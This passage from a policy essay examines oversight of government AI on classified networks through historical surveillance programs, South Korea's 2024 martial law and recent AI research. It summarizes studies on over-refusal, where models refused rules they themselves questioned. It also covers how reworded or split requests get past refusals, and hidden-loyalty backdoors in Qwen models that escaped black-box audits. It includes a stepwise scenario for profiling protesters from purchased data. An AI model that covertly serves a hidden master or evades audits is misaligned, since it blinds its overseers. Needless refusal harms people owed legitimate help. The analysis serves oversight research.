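Members of Congress and their staff received 17 briefings before the Times published its story. The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, said that nobody at his briefings ever suggested stopping the program. But in 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president that he could not evaluate the program, partly because the secrecy rules kept him from consulting staff or a lawyer. He kept a sealed copy of the letter in case anyone later doubted that he had objected.

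The surveillance court had more power than Rockefeller because it could refuse to renew the phone program. But for almost three years the NSA gave the court a false description of how it used the phone records. In January 2009 the agency was automatically comparing new records with a list of 17,835 phone numbers. Only 1,935 of them, about 11 percent, had met the court's standard for suspicion.

These cases are strong evidence that secrecy can weaken oversight even when overseers know a program exists. They don't show that overseers would be equally weak today, because several of the reforms in the table were responses to these failures.

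### How companies and computers changed SHAMROCK

SHAMROCK is the closest historical parallel to the disputes of 2026, because the government needed private companies to cooperate. During the Second World War, military censors had access to all international telegrams. In August 1945 the Army asked the telegraph companies to let it keep copying foreign governments' messages in peacetime. The companies' lawyers advised against it, and an ITT official "very definitely and finally refused", according to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*.

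The Army then got Western Union to agree and went back to ITT. Army representatives suggested to a vice president that ITT would not want to be the only company that refused. ITT gave in that day, on condition that the attorney general did not find the program illegal. The Pentagon found other suppliers in much the same way after Anthropic refused its terms. In both cases, one company's refusal had little effect once its competitors agreed.

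The executives also feared their own workers. The communications union often reported small violations of the rules, and the executives expected serious trouble if it found out about this one, so they told only two or three people in each company. A company that runs a classified cloud with very few staff would have less to fear from its workers.

The Army had asked for foreign governments' messages, but RCA and ITT eventually handed over almost all their international traffic. The companies apparently never asked what the NSA did with it.

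For most of the program's first two decades, staff sorted paper tapes and microfilm by hand, and there was too much material to select telegrams by their content. Then RCA began storing its messages on magnetic tape, and by 1964 the NSA could search them by computer for names on its watch lists. This made the program much more dangerous to Americans, although the agency gained no new legal powers. AI could make collections that agencies already hold more dangerous in a similar way, since a model can search for opinions or plans as well as names.

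In SHAMROCK's last years, analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. At two minutes each, that would be full-time work for about 30 people. Many NSA employees knew of the program, yet it stayed secret for three decades. This weakens one part of the authoritarian-risk argument, the claim that replacing human staff with AI removes a check on the state. Replacing SHAMROCK's analysts with AI would have saved money, but it would not have removed a working check, because none of them had stopped or exposed the program.

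### What ended the programs

The Church Committee concluded that many abusive operations ended "only after they had been exposed or threatened with exposure". The FBI's COINTELPRO program is a good example. On March 8, 1971, burglars broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania. HeinOnline's *COINTELPRO* (2026) recounts that they took more than 1,000 documents and mailed copies to newspapers. The FBI closed the program the following month. One of the stolen papers carried the program's code name, but a reporter had to sue to get documents explaining what it meant, and did not receive them until the end of 1973.

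The Church Committee assigned its investigation of the NSA to L. Britt Snider, a 30-year-old lawyer new to foreign intelligence, and one colleague, as Snider recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK*. The committee first asked the NSA about SHAMROCK in June 1975, but the agency did not confirm it, and in July it offered to tell only two senators. Newspapers then published parts of the story. The agency gave the committee details in September, and Church read a report into the public record in November over the executive branch's objections. In March 1976 the Defense Department told the committee that the NSA had "discovered" another file, which a lower-level employee had been keeping.

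Fear of the courts did a lot to end the NSA's MINARET watch lists, although no court ruled on them. In June 1972 the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups for national security. The next year, the government dropped a criminal case when the defendants seemed likely to force it to reveal that the NSA had intercepted their messages. Attorney General Elliot Richardson told the NSA that the lists were of questionable legality, and that autumn the agency stopped accepting Americans' names.

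A public ruling can restrain a secret program that the judges have never heard of, but this one took more than a year to do so. By then the FBI alone had over 600 people and organizations on the watch lists. No statute stopped the NSA from starting again. The agency had just destroyed its files on a related watch list of suspected drug traffickers, though it usually kept such material for five years or more.

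Lawyers who took over after Yoo left found serious errors in his opinions, and in March 2004 the Justice Department would not certify that the program was legal. The White House counsel signed in its place. Several senior Justice Department and FBI officials were ready to resign, and the White House agreed to modify the program, which the public and most of Congress still did not know about. The officials' refusal changed the program without any leak, but it came more than two years after the program began, and only because the White House had finally let more lawyers see it.

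Of the three newer cases of resistance and exposure, the 2004 revolt and Snowden's leak depended on insiders who understood what a program did, and the Times story depended on officials who talked to reporters. AI might replace technicians like Snowden before it replaces senior lawyers. A secret program would then still have people who could refuse to approve it, but fewer who could reveal it.

### When public capacity checked private companies

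In the 1930s, President Franklin Roosevelt wanted public power plants to be a "yardstick" for private electricity companies' prices. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams and sell electricity, among other things. A household that used 50 kilowatt-hours a month, roughly the national average, paid $1.50 at the TVA's first rates, compared with about $2.75 at the average price nationwide. The main private power company in the region soon cut its rates.

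Private power companies said it was unfair to judge their rates against those of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). The TVA could borrow cheaply, paid less tax, and could assign part of the cost of its dams to flood control and shipping. These advantages helped lower its rates, so the price gap overstates how much more efficient it was. But because the TVA's rates and accounts were public, regulators and customers could at least argue about the comparison.

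The earlier history of one of the same dams suggests that public ownership alone would have achieved much less. The government began building Wilson Dam in Alabama during the First World War to power munitions plants. In the later 1920s it sold the dam's electricity wholesale to a private company, which resold it at its own rates. The government owned the generating capacity, but households had no cheaper public supplier to choose or compare with until the TVA took over the dam and began selling power at published prices.

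The genome race of the 1990s involved a more direct rival. The Human Genome Project, a public effort to read all human DNA, began in 1990 and was expected to take 15 years. In 1998 the scientist Craig Venter helped found Celera, a private company that planned to do it in three years and sell access to the data. The public project sped up, and in June 2000 the two sides announced their first drafts together.

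The public laboratories had agreed in 1996 to post new DNA sequences online within about a day. This gave scientists a free alternative to Celera's database. It also helped Celera, which used the public data in its own draft. The economist Heidi Williams studied genes that Celera had sequenced first and kept under its own terms until the public project sequenced them too. Those genes led to roughly 20 to 30 percent less subsequent research and product development than comparable genes whose sequences had been public from the start.

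Capacity mattered in this case too, because the public Human Genome Project would have had nothing to publish without large sequencing centers. It bought many of its new machines from Celera's parent company. A government can therefore compete with a company while buying equipment from the same corporate group, which is encouraging for agencies that rely on commercial chips and cloud services.

Both projects, though, put pressure on private companies through results that outsiders could use. Households could buy the TVA's electricity and scientists could download the public genome, but a hospital or small business cannot use a model on a classified network. Secret compute may still protect the government itself when a supplier withdraws, which neither project tested. The two projects are weak evidence that secret compute limits the labs' power over everyone else. They are better arguments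 for public computing whose prices, models or test results people can see.

### Congress and the atom

Congress took firm control of the secret wartime atomic program with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act moved the program from the Army to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and gave the government a monopoly over the materials for bombs.

The act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee could hire its own experts and send bills to both chambers, and it later gained a say over the commission's budget. Its leaders used these powers to press for the hydrogen bomb and a nuclear navy, and they often wanted faster progress on civilian reactors than the commission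 did.

Despite its influence, the committee became one of the nuclear industry's strongest supporters. Several of its leading members came from states with major nuclear sites. Most other members of Congress lacked the information to challenge it. In its first years, the committee even chose not to learn how many bombs the country had. The commission still concealed information despite the committee's existence. In 1947, a commission official ordered staff not to release documents about experiments on people if they could damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

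By the early 1970s, critics were attacking the Atomic Energy Commission for both promoting nuclear power and judging whether reactors were safe. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate agency. In 1977, Congress also abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

The committee's history is good evidence that lawmakers can understand and direct classified technology if the law gives them access and staff. It also shows how lawmakers can come to share the goals of the agency they oversee. The NSA has a similar conflict of interest when it tests AI models it also wants to use. A well-informed AI committee might not correct that conflict if its members mainly wanted the agency to have more chips.

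### The night soldiers stalled in Seoul

The best recent evidence of how people respond to a president's unlawful orders comes from South Korean soldiers and officials. On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that he had told 11 cabinet members shortly beforehand and failed to consult nine others properly. A small group could make the decision, but carrying it out took about 1,600 soldiers and 3,100 police officers, according to a later count by prosecutors.

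Soldiers and police surrounded the National Assembly, but enough lawmakers got inside to vote against the decree about two and a half hours after Yoon announced it. The decree lasted around six hours, according to The New Indian Express' *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* (2026).

Some officers used those hours to stall. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the Army's special forces, testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag lawmakers out. Kwak did not carry out the order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that his commander had given him a similar order, and that he told reinforcements to wait before crossing a bridge on the way to the building. Military lawyers objected to an order to seize the election commission's servers, and some of the troops sent there moved slowly. The Constitutional Court,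 which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, said parliament could act quickly because citizens had resisted and soldiers and police had carried out their duties half-heartedly.

Officers facing prosecution had reason to exaggerate their reluctance, and many obeyed at first. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and 18 years in prison for their roles in the insurrection, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Kwak, who had sent troops to parliament but then balked at using them against its members, received the shortest sentence.

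The soldiers' refusal was therefore partial and often quiet, but it mattered because the lawmakers needed only a few hours. Refusing may have been easier for them than for people involved in secret surveillance, because the soldiers could see the people they were supposed to remove, and crowds and television cameras were watching. The telegram analysts of the 1970s worked out of public view and did not see the people they monitored, and each analyst may have known only a small part of the program.

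That night, the head of military counterintelligence asked the national police chief and a senior intelligence official to help find the politicians his teams were supposed to arrest. Both men later said they had not helped. With an AI system that could already search phone and camera data, he might not have needed to ask them. Soldiers would still have had to make the arrests, since nobody in Seoul had machines that could replace them. None of the older cases involved such a replacement either, so there is no direct historical evidence of what happens when machines replace the people who might refuse or leak.

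## Studies and experiments on surveillance, refusal and hidden loyalty

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese police departments that bought facial-recognition AI hired fewer officers a year later, and that a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. This comes close to measuring what happens when machines replace people who might refuse an order, though it doesn't show that any of the officers who weren't hired would have refused. Other researchers have tested how well AI identifies people, how often it refuses authoritarian requests, and whether auditors can discover that it secretly serves someone. They mostly used commercial models or small ones that anyone can download.

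### Facial recognition and protest in China

Beraja and colleagues also tested whether facial recognition reduces protest. They identified 9,267 protests, demands and threats in news reports from 2014 to 2020, and searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from facial-recognition companies. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 of the contracts with these companies.

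Police buy more of this technology after unrest, so a simple comparison could show more protests in places with a lot of it even if it worked well. The researchers got around this by using the weather, which officials can't control. When protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunderstorms affect whether one happens in a particular area that day. The researchers used 18 weather measures to estimate how much unrest to expect in each area and quarter. They then checked whether the same weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more AI.

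It did. With everything measured in standard deviations, a unit for how much a quantity typically varies, their main estimate was:

*Effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × police AI bought so far (compared with the average)*

In an area with an average amount of police AI, one unit of protest-friendly weather raised unrest by 0.92 units. In an area one standard deviation above average, it raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where police had bought both AI and surveillance cameras, but cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by public banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

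The size of the effect is very uncertain. Some versions of the estimate are significant only at the looser 10 percent level, and the data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Unlike the weather, police purchases are not random, so some other difference between areas could explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

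The Chinese police bought these systems through contracts that researchers could look up in a finance ministry database. An authoritarian government has less need to hide its surveillance than a democracy, where public exposure can end a program, as it did with COINTELPRO. The study therefore gives more support to the claim that AI helps a state control people than to the claim that secret computing does.

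It also complicates the counterweight claim, because a government that buys AI to increase its own power may make its suppliers more powerful too. Two years after its first security contract from an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of almost half. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

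Language models can identify people from their writing. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their real identities. The researchers removed the names and links and asked an AI agent to work out who each person was. It identified 226 correctly (67 percent), got 25 wrong, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might need hours.

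The agent also identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews that Anthropic published, and got 2 wrong. These matches are less certain because the researchers had to judge them by hand.

People who link to their real names are easier to identify than people who are trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues expect a smaller share of correct answers on ordinary accounts, but see no reason for wrong guesses to become more common. If an agency checked 100,000 accounts at the rates in the Hacker News test, it would get about 67,000 correct names and 7,400 wrong ones, at a cost of $100,000 to $400,000. If ordinary accounts were ten times harder to identify, it would get about 6,700 correct names and the same 7,400 wrong ones, so more than half the names on its list would be wrong. That might not stop an agency, since many numbers on the NSA's phone list had never met the court's standard.

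These results probably carry over to classified systems better than any others in this field, because an agency could use the same models and add phone records, travel data and intercepted messages. They also show that much of this surveillance doesn't need secret compute. A police department could afford to do it through an ordinary commercial account, although the company might notice and the model might refuse.

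### Whether models refuse authoritarian requests

In March 2026, the political scientist Andrew Hall tested five leading models on 138 scenarios in *The Dictatorship Eval*, including requests to build a mass surveillance system, spread disinformation and target a company's critics. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every direct request, and Google's Gemini resisted most. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, complied with half, and the Chinese model DeepSeek with nearly 80 percent.

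The models refused far less often when the request looked like routine programming. Hall showed them code that plainly belonged to an authoritarian project and asked for a small change, and all five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 had refused to build a system for identifying protest organizers, but it fixed a bug in a social credit database without asking about the purpose. An agency could easily divide its work into requests that each look harmless.

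Newer models seem to resist authoritarian requests more often. *The Alignment Tax*, a Live in the Future blog post, gives July 2026 scores for a later version of the test with 103 scenarios. Claude Fable 5 resisted 91 percent of them, compared with 84 percent for the older Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 85 percent, compared with 76 percent for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted 53 percent, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick resisted none. The post argues that high scores make a model less useful, but a test of authoritarian requests can't show how often a model refuses legitimate work.

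Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a measure called "Undermining liberal democracy", inspired by Hall's test. It covers help with planning coups, rigging elections and conducting politically motivated surveillance. Hall wrote in his newsletter, Free Systems, that Anthropic was using his test for training as well as evaluation. Training on it may improve the models, but it makes the published scenarios less useful for measuring them. Hall therefore wants new scenarios that labs have not seen.

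All these tests have limits. In Hall's March test, other AI models graded the answers, and he had not yet checked their grades against human grades. He also gave the tested models no background instructions, whereas an agency could tell a model that its users are authorized officials with legal approval.

### When refusal helps those in power

Frequent refusals don't necessarily protect the public. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) examined 14,650 requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that had justified exceptions. The models refused 75 percent of them. Most responses included reasons why the rule might not deserve obedience, but the models often refused anyway. A model might likewise refuse to help an official resist an unlawful secrecy order.

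Refusals can also match a government's political interests. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same political requests, set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Models developed in China refused more often when the setting was China. They were also more likely to refuse help with organizing people than with expressing an opinion, even when the plan was a peaceful gathering in support of the government. The researchers can't tell whether Chinese regulation caused this pattern, since the models also differ in training data and design.

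The tendency extends beyond Chinese politics. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, asked ten commercial models for material criticizing governments and leaders around the world. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports that the models refused 34 percent of requests about restrictive countries and 14 percent of those about permissive ones. The people with the most reason to criticize their government were therefore less likely to get help. An agency that customizes a model might also train it to refuse an inspector's questions while obeying the agency's director.

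### Refusals on a classified network

Public refusal rates are a poor guide to what a model would do on a classified network. None of these tests included a model customized for secret work, and there are several reasons to expect such a model to refuse less.

Retraining can remove refusals, and labs already make versions of their models that refuse very little. Anthropic used a "helpful only" version of an earlier Claude to help test Opus 4.8. This version shows that a capable model does not have to refuse requests, though there is no public evidence that any agency has one like it.

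Some protection also comes from software outside the model. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 occasionally helped with extreme requests, including for autonomous weapons, and Anthropic relies partly on this software to deal with the problem. The same safeguards may not be present on a classified network. Claude Gov's monitoring, for instance, can't block requests there.

A user can also reword a refused request and try again. If a model refuses 90 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and a model might refuse every version of a blatant request. But a model in a new conversation usually has no record of the earlier attempts, whereas a soldier who refuses an order remembers it and may warn others.

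Some refusals survive in government use, as the D.C. Circuit noted in Anthropic's case. They can stop a careless official or an early attempt at abuse. They protect much less against a leader who controls the weights and has time to change them, and Hall agrees that a powerful official can always get around a model's guardrails.

### AI that follows the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law. It defines agents as systems that can do computer-based work as competently as human experts. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) applies the idea to government. It argues that before giving an agent official power, it is essential to verify that the agent will obey the law even when someone instructs it not to.

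This would partly replace the check on a leader that is lost when AI replaces soldiers and officials. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes the proposal's central innovation as giving AI agents legal duties without the full rights of a person. In principle, the Pentagon should have little objection if it wants a model only for "any lawful use", since it would lose nothing when the model refused unlawful uses.

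In practice, someone has to decide what the law is. An agent that trusted the executive's lawyers would have accepted John Yoo's opinions and cooperated with the NSA's warrantless interception. An agent that relied on its own reading of the 1978 surveillance law might have refused, but its developer would have had great influence over a disputed question of presidential power. Waiting for a court to rule would often take years.

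One answer is to cover fewer laws. *Law-Following AI 1*, an early version of the idea, proposed that AI follow a defined set of rules rather than every law. That would work best for clear cases, such as refusing to continue a program that a court has ordered to stop. It would help less with surveillance, where officials often commit abuses by stretching the meaning of a vague law. Hall gives the example of an official who wants to "optimize citizen engagement scoring", which could be ordinary administration or the start of a system for punishing critics.

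A model on a classified network can get news of a recent court ruling against the government only from the people who run the machines, and they may be the people the court ruled against. They could also give the model a false legal opinion. An agent could require a ruling with a signature that only the court could produce, but courts and agencies would first have to set up such a system.

Suppliers may also hesitate to build agents like this because the D.C. Circuit's reasoning about Claude's refusals could apply to a model trained to refuse unlawful orders, particularly if the model refused an order that the defense secretary considered lawful.

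The proposal is at an early stage. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarizes their ideas but is not meant to record a consensus.

### Searching for a hidden loyalty

A model could pass tests of refusal and obedience to the law and still secretly favor one person. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could detect a hidden objective by giving a model one and asking four teams to investigate it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

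In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) made three sizes of Qwen 2.5, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, secretly loyal to one politician. When a user held extreme views that could benefit this politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them about 70 percent of the time. Otherwise it behaved almost exactly like the original.

The auditors could only prompt the models and read their output. They tried five methods, making 30 attempts with each method on each model. When they didn't know which politician the model served, they never found the loyalty, even if they knew what kind of situation would reveal it. When they knew the politician, they succeeded in 0 to 5 of the 30 attempts (0 to 17 percent), depending on the method and model. These successes were too few to show which model's loyalty was easiest to detect.

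An automated AI auditor also couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones without knowing the politician. Even when it knew both the politician and the trigger, false alarms were a problem. The smallest loyal model showed the behavior in 40 percent of these audits, but the unmodified version gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent. The exact figures aren't reliable because each model had only 20 audits, but an auditor who saw one suspicious answer could easily accuse the wrong model.

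Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor found suspicious examples even when they were only about 3 percent of the data, though it became less accurate as they got rarer. If 3 percent of examples are bad, a random sample of 100 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If only one in 10,000 is bad, the auditor needs a sample of about 30,000 for the same chance, and then has to recognize the bad example. An AI monitor could read that many if it had access to the data.

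| What the auditor can use | Result in experiments | Who has this for a model on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with the model, without knowing whom it serves | No success in Lamerton and Roger's questioning tests | Cleared users |
| Conversations, knowing whom it might serve | 0 to 17 percent of attempts succeeded | Cleared users who already suspect someone |
| Weights and training data | All three teams with this access succeeded in the experiment by Marks and colleagues | The lab has the original weights and data. The agency or its cloud company has the copy in use and any data added later |

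Journalists and most members of the public have none of this access, and the people who have it may each hold only part of the evidence. An agency that suspects a lab of planting a loyalty can study the weights on its own machines, but the lab has the original training records. If the agency later adds a loyalty to its own leader, the lab can't see the changed model. An inspector would need the original records to investigate the lab, and the changed model and the data the agency added to investigate the agency.

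It is unclear how well these results apply to the strongest models. The largest model Lamerton and Roger tested had 32 billion weights, probably far fewer than a frontier model has, and they did not test methods that look inside a model. They mention earlier work in which simple tools for reading a model's internal activity detected some planted behaviors, but nobody knows whether they would work on a model trained to evade them. The NSA could use such tools on any model whose weights it holds, and it has better computers than most academic researchers. But frontier models may also be better at recognizing an audit, as Claude Mythos 5.2 seemed to be when the UK AI Security Institute tested it. Finding no hidden loyalty by questioning a classified model would therefore be very weak evidence that it has none.

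## Executive rules and internal watchdogs

An inspector needs access that the executive controls to examine a model on a classified network, so oversight depends heavily on the rules the executive sets for itself. President Joe Biden set such rules for AI in NSM-25, issued in October 2024, and President Donald Trump replaced it with NSPM-11 in June 2026.

### Biden's list of forbidden uses

In NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on AI*, the White House told the military and the spy agencies to use more AI. An accompanying public framework set limits for national security systems, a legal category of government information systems used for intelligence, military or related work. Ordinary AI rules often exempt these systems.

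The framework banned some uses outright, including:

- tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech
- working out a person's religion or political identity from biometric data alone, such as an image of their face
- removing people from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

It allowed other "high-impact" uses, such as labeling someone a suspected terrorist when this could affect the person's liberty or job, but required extra safeguards. An agency first had to weigh the risks and test the system in realistic conditions. It also had to train the operators, monitor the results and keep a list of all its high-impact uses. The agency's chief AI officer could waive some of these requirements for up to a year at a time.

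The bans had gaps. An agency that tracked protesters partly because it feared violence could say it wasn't doing so "solely" for their opinions. Agencies also judged their own compliance, but the assessments and lists would have given an inspector records to review later. The framework lasted about 19 months, and too little is public to tell whether it prevented any abuse.

### What NSPM-11 changed

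NSPM-11 withdrew NSM-25 and its accompanying guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift in priority from governance to adoption. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who assessed NSPM-11 with Nguyen for the Council on Foreign Relations, sees more continuity than change. Both views can be right because the two memorandums have similar aims but NSPM-11 contains far fewer specific rules.

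**Faster adoption.** Agencies must make the most advanced models widely available "without delay" and buy from several suppliers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that demand for AI is surging. There is a good case for both requirements, since an analyst with an outdated model may miss a threat, and an agency with one supplier is easy to pressure. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* says that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the memorandum's plans to update policies and hire technical staff. The risk is that agencies put models into use before testing them properly. NSPM-11 requires "rigorous" testing but leaves the methods to later documents.

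Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable, weaken or significantly change an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If soldiers rely on a model to spot incoming drones, for example, the supplier shouldn't be able to switch it off during a contract dispute.

A contract that forbids a company to shut down AI that the government uses doesn't always remove the company's ability to do so. Anthropic showed in court that it had no access to its deployed model. But Amazon runs most of the clouds on which the spy agencies use AI, and its administrators can presumably shut down a machine whatever the contract says. Full compliance might require the government to run the machines itself.

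The rule also covers only outsiders, so under the public text, an official who wants to retrain a model to stop refusing certain orders needs no approval from outside the agency. NSPM-11 requires AI to be "steerable", meaning that its operators can shape its internal behavior to pursue their objectives. Officials could cite this as a reason to reject a model trained to refuse unlawful orders, although the memorandum also requires AI to operate within the law.

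As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" contrary to these policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) highlights this as a main point for government contractors. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require anyone to tell Congress or the public.

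**No unlawful surveillance.** NSPM-11 forbids national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The ban took effect immediately and gives cautious officials a presidential order to cite. But it adds few new restrictions, because unlawful surveillance was already prohibited.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, makes two main criticisms. The first, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), is that the memorandum gives agencies almost no detail on how to protect rights, whereas the 2024 framework listed concrete steps. That was true in June, but NSPM-11 also ordered a new governance policy that is to be as consistent as is appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies. Those rules require testing, impact assessments and human oversight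 for high-impact AI. If the new policy follows those rules, it could restore much of what the memorandum removed.

EPIC also objects to wording about the privacy of "American citizens", because noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too. The wording is careless at best, but its legal effect is probably small. A memorandum can't change the Constitution or a statute, and the same paragraph also refers to constitutional protections in general. Still, an agency that wanted to treat green-card holders less carefully might cite the wording to justify doing so.

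**Responsibility through the chain of command.** Commanders and agency heads answer for how their people use AI. Horowitz supports this and notes that experts from both parties have argued for years that humans must remain accountable for military AI. The rule makes it harder for a general to blame the software for a bad strike. It is much less useful when the order comes from the president, because everyone in the chain answers to the president. The memorandum also says that it gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, so a person harmed by a breach would have to sue under some other law.

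Horowitz's biggest doubt is whether the enforcers can be trusted. He writes that the White House has spent 18 months acting as if executive power had no limits, and that a system of human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances.

NSPM-11 called for a classified annex on sensitive matters, and NSM-25 had one too. There are good reasons to keep some rules secret. For example, a public rule about using AI against a particular country's air defenses would warn that country. But an annex could also contain exceptions to the public rules that only a small group would know about.

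### What appeared by the deadlines

The memorandum gave officials 90 days for some documents and 120 for others, so the deadlines fell on September 3 and October 3, 2026.

| What NSPM-11 ordered | Due | Must the government publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Update to the autonomous-weapons directive | September 3 | No, though the 2023 version is public |
| Policy on AI in national security systems | September 3 | No |
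| Classified annex | September 3 | No |
| Faster buying procedures | October 3 | No |
| Strategy for managing AI risks | October 3 | The memorandum expects publication, but only after White House review |
| Standard methods for testing AI | October 3 | Only "where appropriate" |

No public version of the new weapons directive, the governance policy or the computing roadmap seems to have appeared by early December. Officials may have missed the deadlines or issued some of the documents privately.

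The public can no longer see which AI rules apply to classified work. NSPM-11 withdrew the 2024 framework on the day Trump signed the memorandum, before a replacement was in place. Older laws and agency guidelines still apply, but few of them mention AI. A delay in the central guidance would also delay changes to agencies' own policies, which they are supposed to revise once that guidance is out.

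### The autonomous-weapons directive

The missing update would set the rules for autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's current rule, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires these weapons to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

The directive restricts autonomous weapons less than many people believe. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, explains that the original version required developers to pass a demanding review by senior officials unless their weapon was exempt, as cyber weapons were. It did not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". The 2023 revision kept this basic approach.

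Crowell & Moring warned that the next update could radically change how the United States uses AI in war. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, thinks another update makes sense because the technology has changed, but says everything depends on its content. Definitions may matter as much as the review itself. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon could exempt a weapon from senior review by narrowing the definition, without changing the review.

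The update NSPM-11 calls for is also meant to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". A similar demand in Davidson and colleagues' coup scenario leaves open whether the president or the law comes first. NSPM-11 partly addresses this by defining the chain of command as serving a "lawful objective", but it doesn't explain how a weapon, or the officer in charge of it, should determine whether an objective is lawful.

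A law passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some members of Congress should know more than the public. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has continued with plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed on September 30. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo two months later set deadlines for organizing it.

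### When the executive decides what is lawful

Nguyen thinks the dispute with Anthropic did not settle whether the lab, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what "lawful" means. Deeks points out that in secret work the executive's own lawyers usually decide. The government's purchase of data about Americans shows how much discretion this gives them.

In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. But many phone apps collect location data, and data brokers sell that data. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think the ruling applied to data it bought. It had searched purchased location data from phones inside the United States five times in two and a half years. The NSA later confirmed that it bought some internet records involving Americans. These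 records show which computers connected to each other, but not what they sent.

Suppose an agency wants to know who organized a large protest against the president. With purchased data and a capable model, it could go about it like this:

1. **Buy the records.** The agency pays a broker for a month of location data covering 50,000 phones that were near the protest. Its lawyers reason that any company could buy the same data, so the purchase isn't a search and needs no warrant.
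2. **Find the names.** The data has no names, but most phones spend the night at their owner's home. The model matches addresses with property records and social media accounts. The lawyers see no new collection here, only analysis of information the agency already has.
3. **Rank the people.** The model reads each person's public posts and estimates who is likely to organize another protest. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal records of how people use their right to free speech, but it makes an exception for authorized law enforcement. The lawyers say that the agency is looking for people who might turn violent.

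The agency now has a ranked list of the president's critics, and no judge has seen any of it. The agency has also kept to its contract with the lab, which allows "any lawful use". NSPM-11's ban on unlawful surveillance hasn't stopped the agency, because its lawyers have called every step lawful.

A court might well disagree. The 2018 ruling rested largely on how much a location history reveals about someone's life, and it reveals just as much whether the government demands the data or buys it. But a person on the list would have to learn about it before suing.

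Until recently, the labor required also limited how many people the government could profile. At two hours per person, profiling 50,000 people would keep 50 analysts busy for a year. If a model could profile each person for the $1 to $4 that Lermen and colleagues spent on each attempt to identify a forum user, the total cost would be $50,000 to $200,000. The law on purchased data was much the same before capable AI, but the government could do less under it in practice.

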